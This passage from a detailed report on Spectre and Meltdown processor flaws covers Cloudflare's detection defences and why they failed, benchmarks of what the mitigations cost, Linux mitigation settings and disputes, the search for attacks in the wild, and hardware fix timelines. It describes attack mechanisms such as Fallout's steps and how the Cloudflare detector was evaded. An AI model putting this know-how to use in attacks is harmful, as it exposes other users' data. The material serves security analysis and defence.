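Schwarzl and colleagues ran the attack under favourable conditions, with both programs fixed to one machine at night, when its processors were only 10 to 25% busy. They measured the published accuracy of 99.16% by reading a region of system memory whose address Cloudflare had supplied for the experiment, though they found similar accuracy with the token. If errors are spread evenly, about one character in 15 would still be wrong, so an attacker would have to read some parts again. The defence is still inadequate, because an attacker can choose a quiet data centre, such as one where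 it is night, and repeat the attack.

Dynamic Process Isolation failed for two reasons. First, it moved a suspicious program only after the program had finished, and the attacker could keep one running for 20 hours or more by using a Cloudflare feature for long-lived connections. Second, it divided the number of wrong guesses by a measure of how much code the program had used. Every request to the remote timer ran a lot of harmless code, which raised this measure and lowered the ratio. For a program with 1,000 wrong guesses, extra traffic that raised the measure from 10,000 to 100,000 would cut the ratio from 0.1 to 0.01.

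Schwarzl and Pedersen, who also co-wrote the paper, replied for Cloudflare in August 2026 with *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*. They wrote that the company had already stopped the attack, which dated from research in 2024 and early 2025, and had found no signs of real use in the previous three years. Their post describes the weakness as a limitation in the implementation, while the paper calls both flaws fundamental to this way of detecting attacks. The post is more convincing than the paper on the first flaw, since Cloudflare can isolate a program while it is still running, but less convincing on the second, because an attacker controls how much harmless work the program does.

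The strongest repair, which Cloudflare has used since September 2025, is memory protection keys, a processor feature that works without detection by labelling regions of memory and blocking any thread that lacks the matching key. About 12 keys are available for thousands of customers. If Cloudflare assigned them at random, an attacker would share a key with one victim in 12, and the hardware would block access to the rest, about 92%. Cloudflare therefore rotates the keys so that no two customers within 32 gigabytes of address space share one, and uses a newer version of V8 that confines each program's pointers to its own region. Schwarzl and Pedersen still describe the keys as an incomplete answer to Spectre. Giving every customer a separate process would protect them better, but Cloudflare would lose the capacity it gains by having them share processes.

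## Benchmark measurements of what the defences cost

Published figures for the performance overhead of the Spectre and Meltdown defences range from slightly below zero to more than 800%. Most of the variation comes from which program was tested. The operating system's defences mainly add work when the processor enters or leaves the kernel, so they slow a program that seldom calls the kernel by almost nothing, but can greatly slow one that calls it constantly. Browser defences slow the machine code that the browser generates for a web page.

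### Comparing a machine with itself

Engineers measure how much a defence slows a program by running the program on the same computer with the defence on and then off. Linux has boot options for this, such as `nopti`, which disables KPTI. ISC's *The Performance Effects of Meltdown Bug Mitigation on BIND 9* describes such a test on software that looks up internet names. The testers used a single kernel because an older and a newer kernel might differ in speed for other reasons.

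One benchmark run with a defence and one without it are not enough to measure its effect on performance. In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) found that scores for an unchanged set-up varied by a couple of per cent from run to run, often as much as the effect he was looking for. He repeated each test until the statistical error in the average was small enough.

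One measurement can also give two different percentages. In Hansen's test of KAISER without PCIDs, throughput fell from 5.2 to 2.2 million system calls a second, a loss of 58%, while the time for each call rose from 192 to 455 nanoseconds, an increase of 136%. Any slowdown above 100% must refer to time, because throughput cannot fall by more than 100%.

### The price of a kernel crossing

KPTI adds two page-table changes to each system call, one on entering the kernel and one on leaving it. Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, timed an empty system call with and without KPTI on a 2.4-gigahertz Intel server. They found a fixed overhead of at least 400 to 500 cycles, or about 167 to 208 nanoseconds. Behrens timed a single page-table change on an Intel Broadwell chip at 206 cycles, so two take 412.

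At 200 nanoseconds per crossing, a program that makes 5,000 crossings a second uses an extra 5,000 × 200 = 1,000,000 nanoseconds every second, which is one millisecond, or 0.1% of a core's time. At 100,000 crossings a second the overhead is 2%, and at 1,000,000 it is 20%.

Measurements from Netflix fit this calculation well. Gruss and colleagues report that the company's database services made the most system calls, around 50,000 a second per core, and that their benchmark lost 1.1% of its performance at that rate on a machine with PCIDs, compared with the 1% the calculation gives. The calculation also helps to reconcile two early estimates of KAISER's overhead. The Graz team's 0.28% corresponds to 14,000 crossings a second and Hansen's 5% to 250,000, though the two tested different versions of the patch.

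The fixed overhead is only a minimum. Without PCIDs, the processor also has to refill the TLB after every crossing, and the same Netflix benchmark lost 2.6% of its performance. In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, Gregg (2018), a performance engineer at Netflix, varied the rate of system calls and the amount of memory in regular use. With 100 megabytes in use and only 5,000 calls a second, the overhead of KPTI was 2.1% without PCIDs, about 20 times the calculated figure, and 0.5% with them.

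Gregg then switched to huge pages, which let one TLB entry cover far more memory, and the program ran 3.0% faster than it had before KPTI. The gain came from the huge pages, which can also speed up a machine without KPTI, but a before-and-after comparison can make it look as if KPTI improved performance.

The 800% figure comes from the other end of the same benchmark, where the program did almost nothing except make system calls, more than 10 million a second per core, on a system without PCIDs. The processor was looking up addresses during half of its cycles. Gruss and colleagues doubt that any real application would come close to this rate of system calls.

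Gregg checked his curves against more realistic workloads. For a MySQL database making 75,000 system calls a second per core, the predicted loss was about 4%, and he measured 5% on an 8-core system and 3% on a 64-core one. A stress test with 210,000 system calls and 27,000 switches between threads per second lost 25% instead of the predicted loss of under 12%, which he traced to address lookups. He expected Netflix's own systems to lose between 0.1% and 6%, and less than 2% after tuning.

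### Short operations and whole programs

Ren and colleagues built LEBench, a set of small tests that each repeat one kernel operation, such as reading a file or starting a process. They ran it on Linux versions released over seven years. KPTI slowed the tests by 22% on average, even with PCIDs, and slowed receiving a message by 63%. These percentages are large because the operations are short. The shortest file read took 344 nanoseconds before KPTI, and the paper gives its slowdown as 47% in one passage and 59% in another. That is an extra 162 or 203 nanoseconds, roughly the delay from one crossing.

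Retpolines add time to each indirect jump instead. The largest slowdowns were in `select`, `poll` and `epoll`, which programs use to wait until one of many network connections is ready. The `select` test made 31 indirect jumps, and each retpoline added 30 to 35 cycles, so the call took about 1,000 cycles longer, a slowdown of 68%. The slowdown for `poll` was 89%.

Much of this loss was avoidable. Ren and colleagues found that 95% of the indirect jumps in `select` came from three places in the kernel's code. They changed the code to check for the most common destinations and call them directly. This cut the slowdown from 68% to 5.7% without weakening security, because Spectre v2 cannot exploit direct calls.

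Ren and colleagues sped up the Redis database by as much as 56%, and two popular web servers by 33% and 34%, by undoing eleven changes to Linux. Only two of the eleven were repairs for Spectre and Meltdown, so these speedups don't measure the effect of those repairs alone. Another change was a debugging feature that developers had left on by mistake for 11 months, which added at least 200 to 300 nanoseconds to each crossing, more than KPTI did.

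Prout and colleagues tested servers with Intel Haswell chips in a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, comparing an unprotected system with versions that added KPTI, then retpolines, then new microcode. With all three defences on, opening 1,000 network connections and sending one byte through each took about 15% longer, or 21% with a firewall that makes extra system calls. Writing a 10-megabyte file one byte at a time took 50% longer on a local disk and 33% longer on the shared network file system, where writes were already slow enough to mask some of the added delay.

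Prout and colleagues chose single bytes to show the worst case. A program that wrote the same file in blocks of 4,096 bytes would make about one four-thousandth as many system calls. But they point out that their laboratory runs a vast amount of unoptimised code, because researchers often write a program for a single use.

According to MariaDB's *MyISAM and KPTI*, KPTI could considerably slow full scans of tables in the older MyISAM format. With the same data in the Aria format, which has its own page cache, the largest test took 6.34 seconds without KPTI and 6.30 seconds with it.

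Figures from ordinary servers are much lower than those from worst-case tests. The monitoring company Datadog collects measurements from millions of processor cores. *The Meltdown/Spectre saga* (Kappel and Matson, 2018) reports that from 3 January 2018 the average machine's time in the kernel rose by less than 1% of total processor capacity. The rise was 4 to 5% among the 1% of machines that used the kernel most. The average returned to normal nine days later, presumably because of improved patches. Kappel and Matson compared the machines before and after the patches and could not switch the defences on and off, so other changes may have contributed. The larger rise on kernel-heavy machines is still what KPTI should produce.

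### A cost that the off switch missed

Prout and colleagues also tested two programs that do long calculations and rarely call the kernel, one processing images and the other training a small neural network. KPTI and retpolines had little effect on either. After the microcode update, the image program took 21% longer and the neural network 16% longer. Kernel crossings cannot explain these slowdowns, which were still 19% and 15% when the researchers turned off every software defence but kept the new microcode.

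Behrens tested three other calculation-heavy programs on eight processors and found almost no slowdown, with differences usually within 0.5% and never more than 2%. His results do not refute the earlier result, because he switched defences off through Linux's boot options, which leave the microcode in place. If microcode slows a chip all the time, it does so whether those defences are on or off, and comparing the two does not reveal the slowdown. But the earlier result came from one server model and one microcode version, which was part of a larger firmware update that may have changed other settings. It is evidence that this kind of comparison can miss a slowdown, but gives little indication of how common such slowdowns are.

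### Eight processors from 2014 to 2021

Behrens also compared processor generations, in work published separately as *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022). He tested five Intel and three AMD chips, turning off one defence after another to find which caused each slowdown. On LEBench, the default Linux defences added an overhead of more than 30% on older Intel chips and less than 3% on the latest. The table gives the extra processor cycles he measured for individual defences on four of the chips.

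| Defence | Charged for each | Intel Broadwell (2014) | Intel Cascade Lake (2019) | Intel Ice Lake Server (2021) | AMD Zen 3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPTI, two page-table changes | kernel crossing | 412 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearing internal buffers | kernel crossing | 610 | 458 | 0 | 0 |
| Retpoline | indirect jump | 28 | 49 | 50 | 13 |
| IBRS or eIBRS | indirect jump | 32 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| IBPB | switch between programs | 5,573 | 340 | 836 | 808 |

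The second row is the defence against Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS), a group of attacks that recover data left in small buffers inside the processor. On Broadwell it adds more cycles than KPTI. Together the two add 1,022 cycles, or about 426 nanoseconds at that chip's 2.4 gigahertz, so 100,000 crossings a second would take up 4.3% of processor time, compared with 2% for KPTI alone. Newer Intel chips are immune to both Meltdown and MDS, and AMD's chips never needed either defence, which accounts for most of the fall from 30% to 3%.

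The overhead of retpolines did not fall on newer Intel chips, but Linux stopped using them by default where eIBRS was available. The original IBRS needed a slow write to a control register on every entry to the kernel. T-Systems, a German cloud provider, called the effect on system calls "dramatic".

The defences slowed Firefox by 15 to 25% in the Octane 2 benchmark, and the slowdown was about as large on new chips as on old ones. About half of it came from defences against Spectre v1, which no processor in the study had fixed in hardware. Before each array access, Firefox inserts an instruction that replaces an out-of-range position with zero, and this alone slowed the benchmark by about 4%. Similar checks on the types of objects slowed it by about 6%. A page runs these checks millions of times without entering the kernel.

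Another large part of the slowdown came from Speculative Store Bypass Disable, a processor setting that defends against the Speculative Store Bypass attack. Linux applied it to Firefox automatically until version 5.16, in January 2022, and then left the choice to each program. Firefox had not turned it back on when Behrens wrote, so users of newer kernels regained some speed but were at more risk. When he forced the setting on for the three calculation-heavy programs, the largest slowdown was 34%, and newer chips tended to slow down more than older ones.

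The host's defences slowed programs in virtual machines only slightly in these tests. Behrens ran LEBench inside a virtual machine with the host's defences on and off, and the results stayed within 3% of each other. A test that repeatedly accessed a simulated disk slowed by less than 2% in the median case. That test switched from the virtual machine to the host only tens of thousands of times a second, while LEBench makes millions of system calls.

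Some programs can also run more slowly with a defence off. Linux used to leave one program's floating-point registers in place when it switched to another, and saved them only if the second program tried to use them. An attack called LazyFP could read the leftover values, so Linux now saves and restores the registers at every switch. Modern processors have fast instructions for this, which often take less time than the interruption the old method required. On a chip that no longer needs KPTI or buffer clearing, a small gain of this kind, or ordinary variation between runs, can outweigh the slowdown from the remaining defences.

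### Repairs since 2022

The figure of less than 3% predates Retbleed, Branch History Injection and the later attacks on branch prediction, so it excludes the defences against them. The Retbleed researchers measured 12 to 28% more computation with the defences on, according to Slashdot's *New Working Speculative Execution Attack Sends Intel and AMD Scrambling* (2022). SecurityWeek explains that affected Intel systems were to use IBRS again. Linux developers had rejected IBRS in 2018 as too slow, but Retbleed made it necessary on older chips.

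The slowdown from fixing Branch History Injection depended heavily on the fix. The discoverers first recommended adding retpolines on chips that already had eIBRS. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CPUs Suffer Performance Hit From New Spectre-v2 Mitigations* reports that this reduced performance by 26.7% in a networking test on an Intel Core i9-12900K. Phoronix's *Native BHI Mitigation Performance Benchmarks On Core i9 14900K Under Linux 6.9* found that the 2024 fix had fairly low overhead in real-world programs on recent chips with BHI_DIS_S. Phoronix had not yet tested much older chips, which rely on the software loop.

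The ETH Zurich researchers who discovered Branch Privilege Injection measured a performance loss of up to 2.7% from the 2025 microcode fix on Intel's Alder Lake, according to a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*. Software alternatives reduced performance by 1.6% to 8.3%, depending on the chip. Intel reported in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) that the microcode's effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation between runs. Both microcode findings can be right, because 2.7% was the worst result and Behrens saw unchanged machines vary by a similar amount.

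Adding these percentages would not give a meaningful total, because they come from different programs and chips, and some repairs replace earlier ones. Researchers also disagree about whether the total slowdown is growing or shrinking. Behrens was cautiously optimistic in 2022, because every defence that still caused a large slowdown on new chips dated from the attacks of 2018. In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), Randal expected many generations of hardware to slow down under growing layers of defences and still remain vulnerable. Hardware fixes for Meltdown and MDS support Behrens. Randal has the better case on branch prediction, because Retbleed and its successors have required repeated new repairs, though the most recent ones with published measurements caused fairly small slowdowns on new chips.

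### What the benchmarks leave out

These tests record no slowdown from a defence built into the circuits if nobody can turn it off. The zeros for KPTI on newer chips mean that Linux has no extra work to do. The tests do not measure whether the chip would be faster if its designers had kept the old shortcut. Behrens notes that makers publish few details of their hardware defences, so outsiders cannot easily estimate any lost speed.

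Benchmarks of default settings also exclude defences that developers rejected as too slow, so they measure the overhead of only partial protection. Full protection against MDS on affected chips requires turning off hyper-threading, Intel's name for running two threads on one core. Behrens expected this to slow programs even more than clearing the buffers, and Linux leaves hyper-threading on because its developers judged the risk acceptable. The abstract of *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference for Linux developers, describes complete protection between virtual machines as requiring very frequent flushing and the halting of neighbouring cores, with an "unacceptable" loss of performance in realistic use.

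The percentages also leave out engineers' time. *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019) reports that even before these repairs, Red Hat and SUSE normally needed 6 to 18 months to tune a new Linux kernel for business customers. Gregg's estimate of under 2% for Netflix assumed that engineers would upgrade kernels, set up huge pages and find unnecessary system calls. Prout and colleagues' laboratory had left its inefficient programs alone because fixing them took more staff time than it saved, but larger penalties for system calls made fixing them more worthwhile.

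A small average slowdown can require new equipment immediately if some machines are already near capacity. Datadog had to add Redis servers when its own suddenly became much busier on 3 January 2018.

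## Observation of machines in use: defences switched off and attacks looked for

An owner whose machines run short of capacity can buy more, as Datadog did, or turn off some of the defences. The risk added by turning them off depends on whose code the machines run and whether anyone uses these attacks outside the laboratory.

### Machines with and without the repairs

There is little direct evidence of how many machines have the patches. In 2021 SecurityWeek made an informed guess, without giving a number, that many devices were probably still vulnerable, partly because the patches slowed them down and partly because the risk of a real attack seemed fairly low.

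The rise in kernel time that Datadog measured from 3 January 2018 is indirect evidence that some of its customers' machines received KPTI within days. The average can't show how many, because a small rise on every machine and a large rise on a few can produce the same average. Companies that pay for monitoring probably patch sooner than most owners, and the measurements don't cover home computers or phones.

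Even a reliable percentage would be hard to interpret. A computer may have KPTI from 2018 but lack the Retbleed fix of 2022, or have a new kernel but old microcode. Its exact Linux version matters too, because developers have changed which defences are on by default.

### How STIBP became optional

In late 2018 Linux developers enabled STIBP by default in the upcoming version 4.20 and copied the change into four older series. STIBP separates predictions between threads on one core. *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) describes the reports of slower machines that soon followed.

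Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its kernel, called on 18 November for a rethink of enabling the STIBP defence by default (*STIBP by default.. Revert?*, 2018). He complained that nobody discussing the patch had mentioned its effect on performance, although some workloads had slowed by 50%. He wanted a default that preserved performance, with a single warning and an option for worried owners to turn the defence on. He argued that STIBP did nothing for people who really cared about such attacks, because they had already disabled hyper-threading. In a second message that day, he objected that the patch penalised the people who didn't want it.

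Jiri Kosina, who had submitted the patch, was willing to make it optional but not simply to remove it. In a message archived by LKML (2018), he warned that removal would leave owners no remedy except turning hyper-threading off, which might slow some workloads even more. He also thought it inconsistent to use IBPB to protect programs from one another while leaving threads on the same core unprotected.

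Torvalds was right about owners who had already disabled hyper-threading, but some people wanted the protection and needed to keep the second thread. A set of 28 changes posted by Gleixner eventually served both groups by leaving STIBP off for most programs, while letting individual programs request it and administrators turn it on for everything. Meanwhile, developers had removed the original patch from three of the four older series. The fourth, 4.18, no longer received updates, so anyone who stayed on its last release kept the slow default.

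The kernel could not have made this choice automatically. In a comment below Corbet's article, Hansen explained that the kernel has very little information about which threads trust each other. He added that STIBP might barely slow newer processors, so a default that made sense in 2018 may not suit them.

### Defences declined and a duplicate removed

After the STIBP dispute, Molnar promised to require performance measurements before accepting new defences. Performance was also the main objection to a defence against GhostRace, a form of Spectre v1 that VUSec and IBM researchers made public in 2024.

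VUSec's *GhostRace* describes an attack on the locks that keep two threads from changing the same data at once. The kernel tests a lock with a conditional branch, so a processor can wrongly predict that the lock is free and transiently run the code the lock protects. That code may then use memory that another thread has just released. The researchers found 1,283 potentially exploitable gadgets of this kind in Linux and read kernel memory at 12 kilobytes a second.

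The proposed repair adds an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of the lock operation. It changes two lines of the kernel and slowed LMBench, a set of short tests, by about 5% on average. Linux developers said they had "no immediate plans" to adopt it because of performance concerns. They limited the flood of interrupts that the attack used to stall its victim, but VUSec's experiments showed that this didn't completely fix the vulnerability.

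Intel's *GhostRace* (2024) states that the existing guidance for Spectre v1 is effective and that no new defence is required. But that guidance protects only code where developers apply it, and Linux developers had decided not to add the barrier to these locks. Phoronix reports that after the Branch Target Reuse attack of 2026, Mozilla considered flushing predictions in Firefox's JavaScript engine but gave priority to work on site isolation.

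In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, agreed to remove a defence from Intel's Compute Runtime, software that lets programs do general calculations on a graphics chip. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* quotes Phoronix's report that building the software without the defence could make it up to 20% faster. Canonical planned the change for Ubuntu 25.10. Intel already used the same setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance*.

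Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, quotes the companies' reasoning. The kernel already had defences against Spectre, so another in the Compute Runtime added too little security to justify the slowdown, and a warning would alert people who ran modified kernels without those defences. Schneier agreed with the decision, but his headline makes it sound broader than it was. Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025) points out that the change did not affect the kernel's defences. The 20% speed gain is also a maximum and applies only to calculations on the graphics chip, so most Ubuntu programs would gain nothing.

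### Which machines can do without

A Linux owner can go much further than Canonical with the boot option `mitigations=off`, which turns off the kernel's defences against processor flaws all at once. Since 2025 owners have also been able to choose defences by type of attacker. Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* lists five types of attack:

- a program attacking the kernel
- a program attacking another program
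- a virtual machine attacking its host
- a virtual machine attacking another virtual machine
- a program or virtual machine attacking code on the other thread of its core.

An owner can switch off the defences against any of these types of attack, and Linux keeps any defence still needed against another type. For example, a company's server might run strangers' virtual machines but no untrusted programs outside them. The company can switch off the defences against programs attacking the kernel. Linux then turns off KPTI, because Meltdown matters only for that type of attack, but keeps the Retbleed repair, because a virtual machine could use Retbleed to attack the host.

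| Machine | Suitable setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared server with untrusted users | `mitigations=auto` (the default) | Any user might attack the kernel or another user |
| Host for strangers' virtual machines that share cores | `mitigations=auto,nosmt` | Stopping some attacks between threads requires turning hyper-threading off |
| Host for strangers' virtual machines, with only trusted programs outside them | `mitigations=auto,no_user_kernel,no_user_user` | Only the virtual machines are a threat |
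| Host for one untrusted virtual machine | `mitigations=auto,no_guest_guest` | There is no second virtual machine to attack |
| Isolated machine running only its owner's code | `mitigations=off` | No stranger's program can start an attack |

A host can leave hyper-threading on if its scheduler never puts two customers on the same core. Keeping only the defences between programs protects less than it appears to, because one program could still read another's data through the kernel, which maps all physical memory.

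There is a strong case for switching off the defences on an isolated machine, because all these attacks need hostile code running on the computer. The benchmarks suggest that doing so speeds up such a machine most if it has an old processor and calls the kernel constantly.

The choice is harder on an ordinary desktop, because its browser runs code from whatever sites the user visits. The Linux kernel documentation says that the flaws have generally not been shown to be exploitable from inside a browser's sandbox, and suggests that single-user systems consider dropping the defences between programs and the kernel. But a browser's site isolation depends on the operating system to keep processes separate. Leaving the operating system's protections on, as they are by default, is safer, because anyone who turns them off is relying on nobody having built the attack yet.

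Settings also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Linux developers put the repairs for newly discovered flaws under the existing controls, which saves administrators work, but someone who chose `off` because of Meltdown also turns off the repairs for Retbleed and VMScape. A test machine may later become a shared server, and an engineer may copy its settings to hundreds of others. Owners who use the finer controls likewise have to remember to restore the defences between virtual machines when they add a second one. When a distribution changes a default, it makes the choice for people who may never learn of it. Canonical warns owners of unprotected kernels, but they may not read the warning.

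### The search for real attacks

Soon after the disclosure in 2018, security companies saw a jump in Spectre and Meltdown files on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for malware. These were harmless variations on the researchers' published demonstrations, according to The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online*.

Three years later, Julien Voisin's *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021) reported a more serious find, working Spectre exploits for Linux and Windows that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal in February. On a vulnerable computer in his laboratory, the Linux version copied the file of password hashes in a couple of minutes. None of VirusTotal's scanners had detected it before he published his analysis.

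The exploits probably came from CANVAS, a commercial tool for testing an organisation's security. Its maker, Immunity, had advertised a Spectre exploit to customers in February 2018. According to The Record, pirated copies of CANVAS had been circulating since at least October 2020, so criminals could have obtained the exploit, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. It would probably have failed on an up-to-date system, because Linux developers had apparently fixed the relevant code in 2018.

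No confirmed attack with Spectre or Meltdown appears to have become public, more than five years after The Record expected the exploit to spread to malware authors. The latest reports collected in The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack*, up to 13 November 2026, describe demonstrations by researchers. The newest, Mior and Skyfall, let a server's operator read virtual machines that AMD's technology is meant to protect from the operator. None of Linux's five controls covers attacks by an operator on a virtual machine.

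Schwarzl and Pedersen reported no sign of exploitation at Cloudflare, but this is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because the company's detector had also missed the researchers' test attack. Cloudflare is now investigating whether it could detect such attacks from an attacker's repeated exchanges with a remote timer.

### How much the lack of attacks proves

A Spectre attack leaves no traces in ordinary logs and need not crash the victim or change any file. If a thief later logs in with a stolen password, the login looks valid, and investigators may assume that the user gave the password away. Official lists of exploited flaws, such as the catalogue of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, depend on somebody detecting an attack, so they can miss Spectre attacks too.

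The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators recognise one Spectre attack in a hundred, each independently of the others. The chance that they miss every attack is then about 90% (0.99¹⁰) for 10 attacks, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. Under these assumptions, routine criminal use would almost certainly have been detected by now, but a few careful operations by an intelligence service could easily have gone unnoticed.

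Attackers also have easier options. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-day flaws (those attackers use before a repair exists) in real attacks during 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Schneier argues that it is hard to get Spectre attacks working and to extract useful data with them. This argument is most convincing for malware on a personal computer, which can often read the user's files directly. It is less convincing for a cloud customer trying to read another customer's data, who faces much stronger barriers and could gain far more by getting past them.

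After eight years of research, VUSec wrote that the security community still doubted how far these flaws endanger real systems. The danger is hard to judge partly because the major browsers and Linux had defences on by default for most of that time, so the record of attacks gives little indication of how often criminals would attack without them. That record is better evidence for Canonical's decision to remove a duplicate defence than for removing the kernel's own defences from a machine that runs strangers' code.

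## The product record: years from disclosure to fixes in silicon

A software defence works only if the owner installs it and leaves it switched on. A hardware fix requires neither, but it protects only people who buy a new chip.

Intel maintains a table, *Affected Processors*, with a row for each processor and a column for each flaw. Each entry shows either that the processor is unaffected or which combination of hardware, microcode and software protects it. The timeline below combines versions of the table from 2024 to August 2026 with the dates the chips went on sale.

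| Flaw | First Intel chips with a hardware change | On sale | Months since the June 2017 report | Months since the January 2018 disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Whiskey Lake U (laptops) | Autumn 2018 | 15 to 17 | 8 to 10 |
| Meltdown | Coffee Lake Refresh (desktops) | October 2018 | 16 | 9 |
| Meltdown | Cascade Lake (servers) | April 2019 | 22 | 15 |
| Spectre v2, in part | Cascade Lake (servers) | April 2019 | 22 | 15 |
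| Spectre v1 | None by August 2026 | – | 110 so far | 103 so far |

Intel lists both Whiskey Lake U (Intel, 2025) and Cascade Lake (Intel, 2024) as unaffected by Meltdown. CRN's *Intel Hardware Fixes For Spectre, Meltdown & More* reported that Whiskey Lake would counter Spectre v2 with a mix of firmware and hardware, but Intel's table lists only microcode and software. The table is consistent with an Intel spokesperson's statement to CRN, for the same article, that hardware defences against Spectre v2 would come in future Core chips.

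Buyers could not tell from a chip's age or generation whether it had fixes in silicon. At an event in October 2018, Intel presented its first desktop chips with hardware fixes and a new workstation processor, the Xeon W-3175X. According to AnandTech's *Intel’s New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*, the Xeon still relied on software and firmware for protection. Intel also lists two "9th generation" Coffee Lake models, one of which is unaffected by Meltdown while the other needs the software fix.

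AMD did not need to fix Meltdown, but in January 2018 it promised to add changes against Spectre to its next core, Zen 2. The first Zen 2 desktop chips went on sale 18 months later, in July 2019. Arm's fixes are harder to date because Arm mostly licenses designs for other companies to build. A repaired core reaches buyers only when one of those companies sells a chip that contains it.

### What changed in the circuits

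The chips fixed against Meltdown no longer pass forbidden data on to later instructions. They also report a flag called RDCL_NO, after "rogue data cache load", Intel's name for Meltdown. An operating system that finds the flag can leave KPTI off.

Intel's hardware change for Spectre v2 is eIBRS, which labels each prediction with a privilege level. Intel lists the fix for this flaw as "Hardware + Software" because the kernel still has to turn eIBRS on and flush the predictor between programs. Researchers have since found several ways to bypass the labels.

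Spectre v1 has had no comparable change. Intel still lists "Software" as the defence against it on recent designs such as Lunar Lake for laptops and Granite Rapids for servers. Programmers and compilers have to find the dangerous bounds checks and protect them one by one.

### Why a chip takes years and some fixes did not

A new processor core usually takes several years to develop. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised language, simulate them and lay out the transistors. A factory then spends months making test chips. The engineers correct the faults they find in these and order another batch before mass production begins. Even a small change made late in the process means repeating most of the later steps.

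The first fixed laptop chips came out too soon after Horn's report to use new cores, so Intel must have altered existing designs. Coffee Lake Refresh was a revision, as its name suggests. Stackscale's *Cascade Lake features and hardware mitigations* describes Cascade Lake, the server chip, as an optimised version of Skylake.

Meltdown suited this approach because the fix was local and AMD's processors already had it. Some Intel processors did not leak data either. Intel lists Denverton, a small server chip it began selling in 2017, as unaffected, so the discoverers' statement that Meltdown affected "effectively every processor since 1995" was a little too broad.

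Intel also had a commercial reason to hurry, because a chip that did not need KPTI would recover some of the performance lost to the existing patches. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations* put that loss at up to 10% for some business workloads and higher for storage.

Intel's spokesperson told CRN that progress on the other flaws was slower because of their complexity. That is plausible for Spectre v2, where the processor has to store a label with every prediction and compare it at every lookup. Spectre v1 is difficult for a different reason, which is that nobody has shown Intel a local change that would remove the flaw without slowing the processor.

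### From the first fixed chip to a fixed fleet

The timeline gives the dates when a careful buyer could first avoid a flaw, but most machines in use were older. Suppose a company runs only Intel servers, keeps each for six years and replaces one seventy-second of the fleet every month. If every server it buys from April 2019 has a fixed chip, half the fleet is free of Meltdown in April 2022, 51 months after the public disclosure, and all of it in April 2025, 87 months after. The first fixed server chip arrived 15 months after the disclosure.

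The six-year service life and the clean switch to new models in April 2019 are both assumptions. If half of the servers bought in the first year still had older chips, perhaps at a discount, only 42% of the fleet would be fixed in April 2022. About 8% would still be vulnerable in April 2025, and the last of those machines would leave service a year later. Home computers and equipment built into factories or hospitals may well stay in use longer than rented servers.

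Intel's table is of limited use for checking such estimates against real machines. It covers supported products, and Intel warns that it may remove processors from the table after their servicing period ends and may not evaluate them for new flaws. The oldest processors are therefore the most likely to be missing.

### Fixed chips and the relatives of Meltdown

Machines protected against Meltdown could still be vulnerable to related flaws such as Foreshadow, which became public in August 2018, before the first chips with a Meltdown fix were on sale. When the kernel removes a page from memory, it marks the page's table entry as "not present", and any read through that entry raises a fault. Vulnerable Intel chips transiently continued the read using the physical address left in the entry, and passed on any data the nearest cache held for that address. KPTI does not prevent this, because it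 assumes that a program cannot reach memory outside its current address map. Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) report in *Fallout* that Foreshadow broke into Intel's SGX enclaves, which are meant to hide data even from the operating system, and crossed between virtual machines on one host. Intel included a fix for Foreshadow in the same chips that fixed Meltdown.

The data-sampling attacks of May 2019 affected the new hardware more severely. Minkin and colleagues asked whether owners of the fixed chips could safely switch off the software defences, and concluded from their own attack, Fallout, that this was unsafe.

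Fallout takes data from the store buffer, a short queue where the processor keeps values that a program has written but that have not yet reached the cache. If a later instruction reads the same address, the processor hands it the queued value directly. To save time, it first compares only part of the two addresses. In a Fallout attack:

1. The kernel writes a secret, which waits in the store buffer.
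2. The attacker's program reads a different address that is bound to raise a fault, chosen so that part of it matches the address of the secret.
3. The processor marks the read as faulty but transiently hands over the kernel's value, which the program records in the cache.

The repair for Meltdown does not apply, because the attacker never reads the address where the secret is stored.

Minkin and colleagues found the leak on every Intel generation they tested, and Coffee Lake Refresh, with its new hardware defence against Meltdown, was more exposed than the older chips. They trace this to changes in how that chip raises and suppresses faults, but in one passage they say only that the defence is "possibly" to blame, so it is not certain that it made the chip worse. AMD, Arm and IBM told them their own processors were not vulnerable. Intel had already found a similar problem internally when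 Minkin and colleagues reported theirs in January 2019.

The table lists Whiskey Lake U and the fixed Coffee Lake S as unaffected by Meltdown and Foreshadow, but both still need microcode and software mitigations for all three data-sampling flaws listed for 2019. A later revision with the same model number as Coffee Lake S is also unaffected by those three, so Intel fixed them within one product line. On the chips that still had these flaws, Linux left KPTI off and relied on clearing the buffers.

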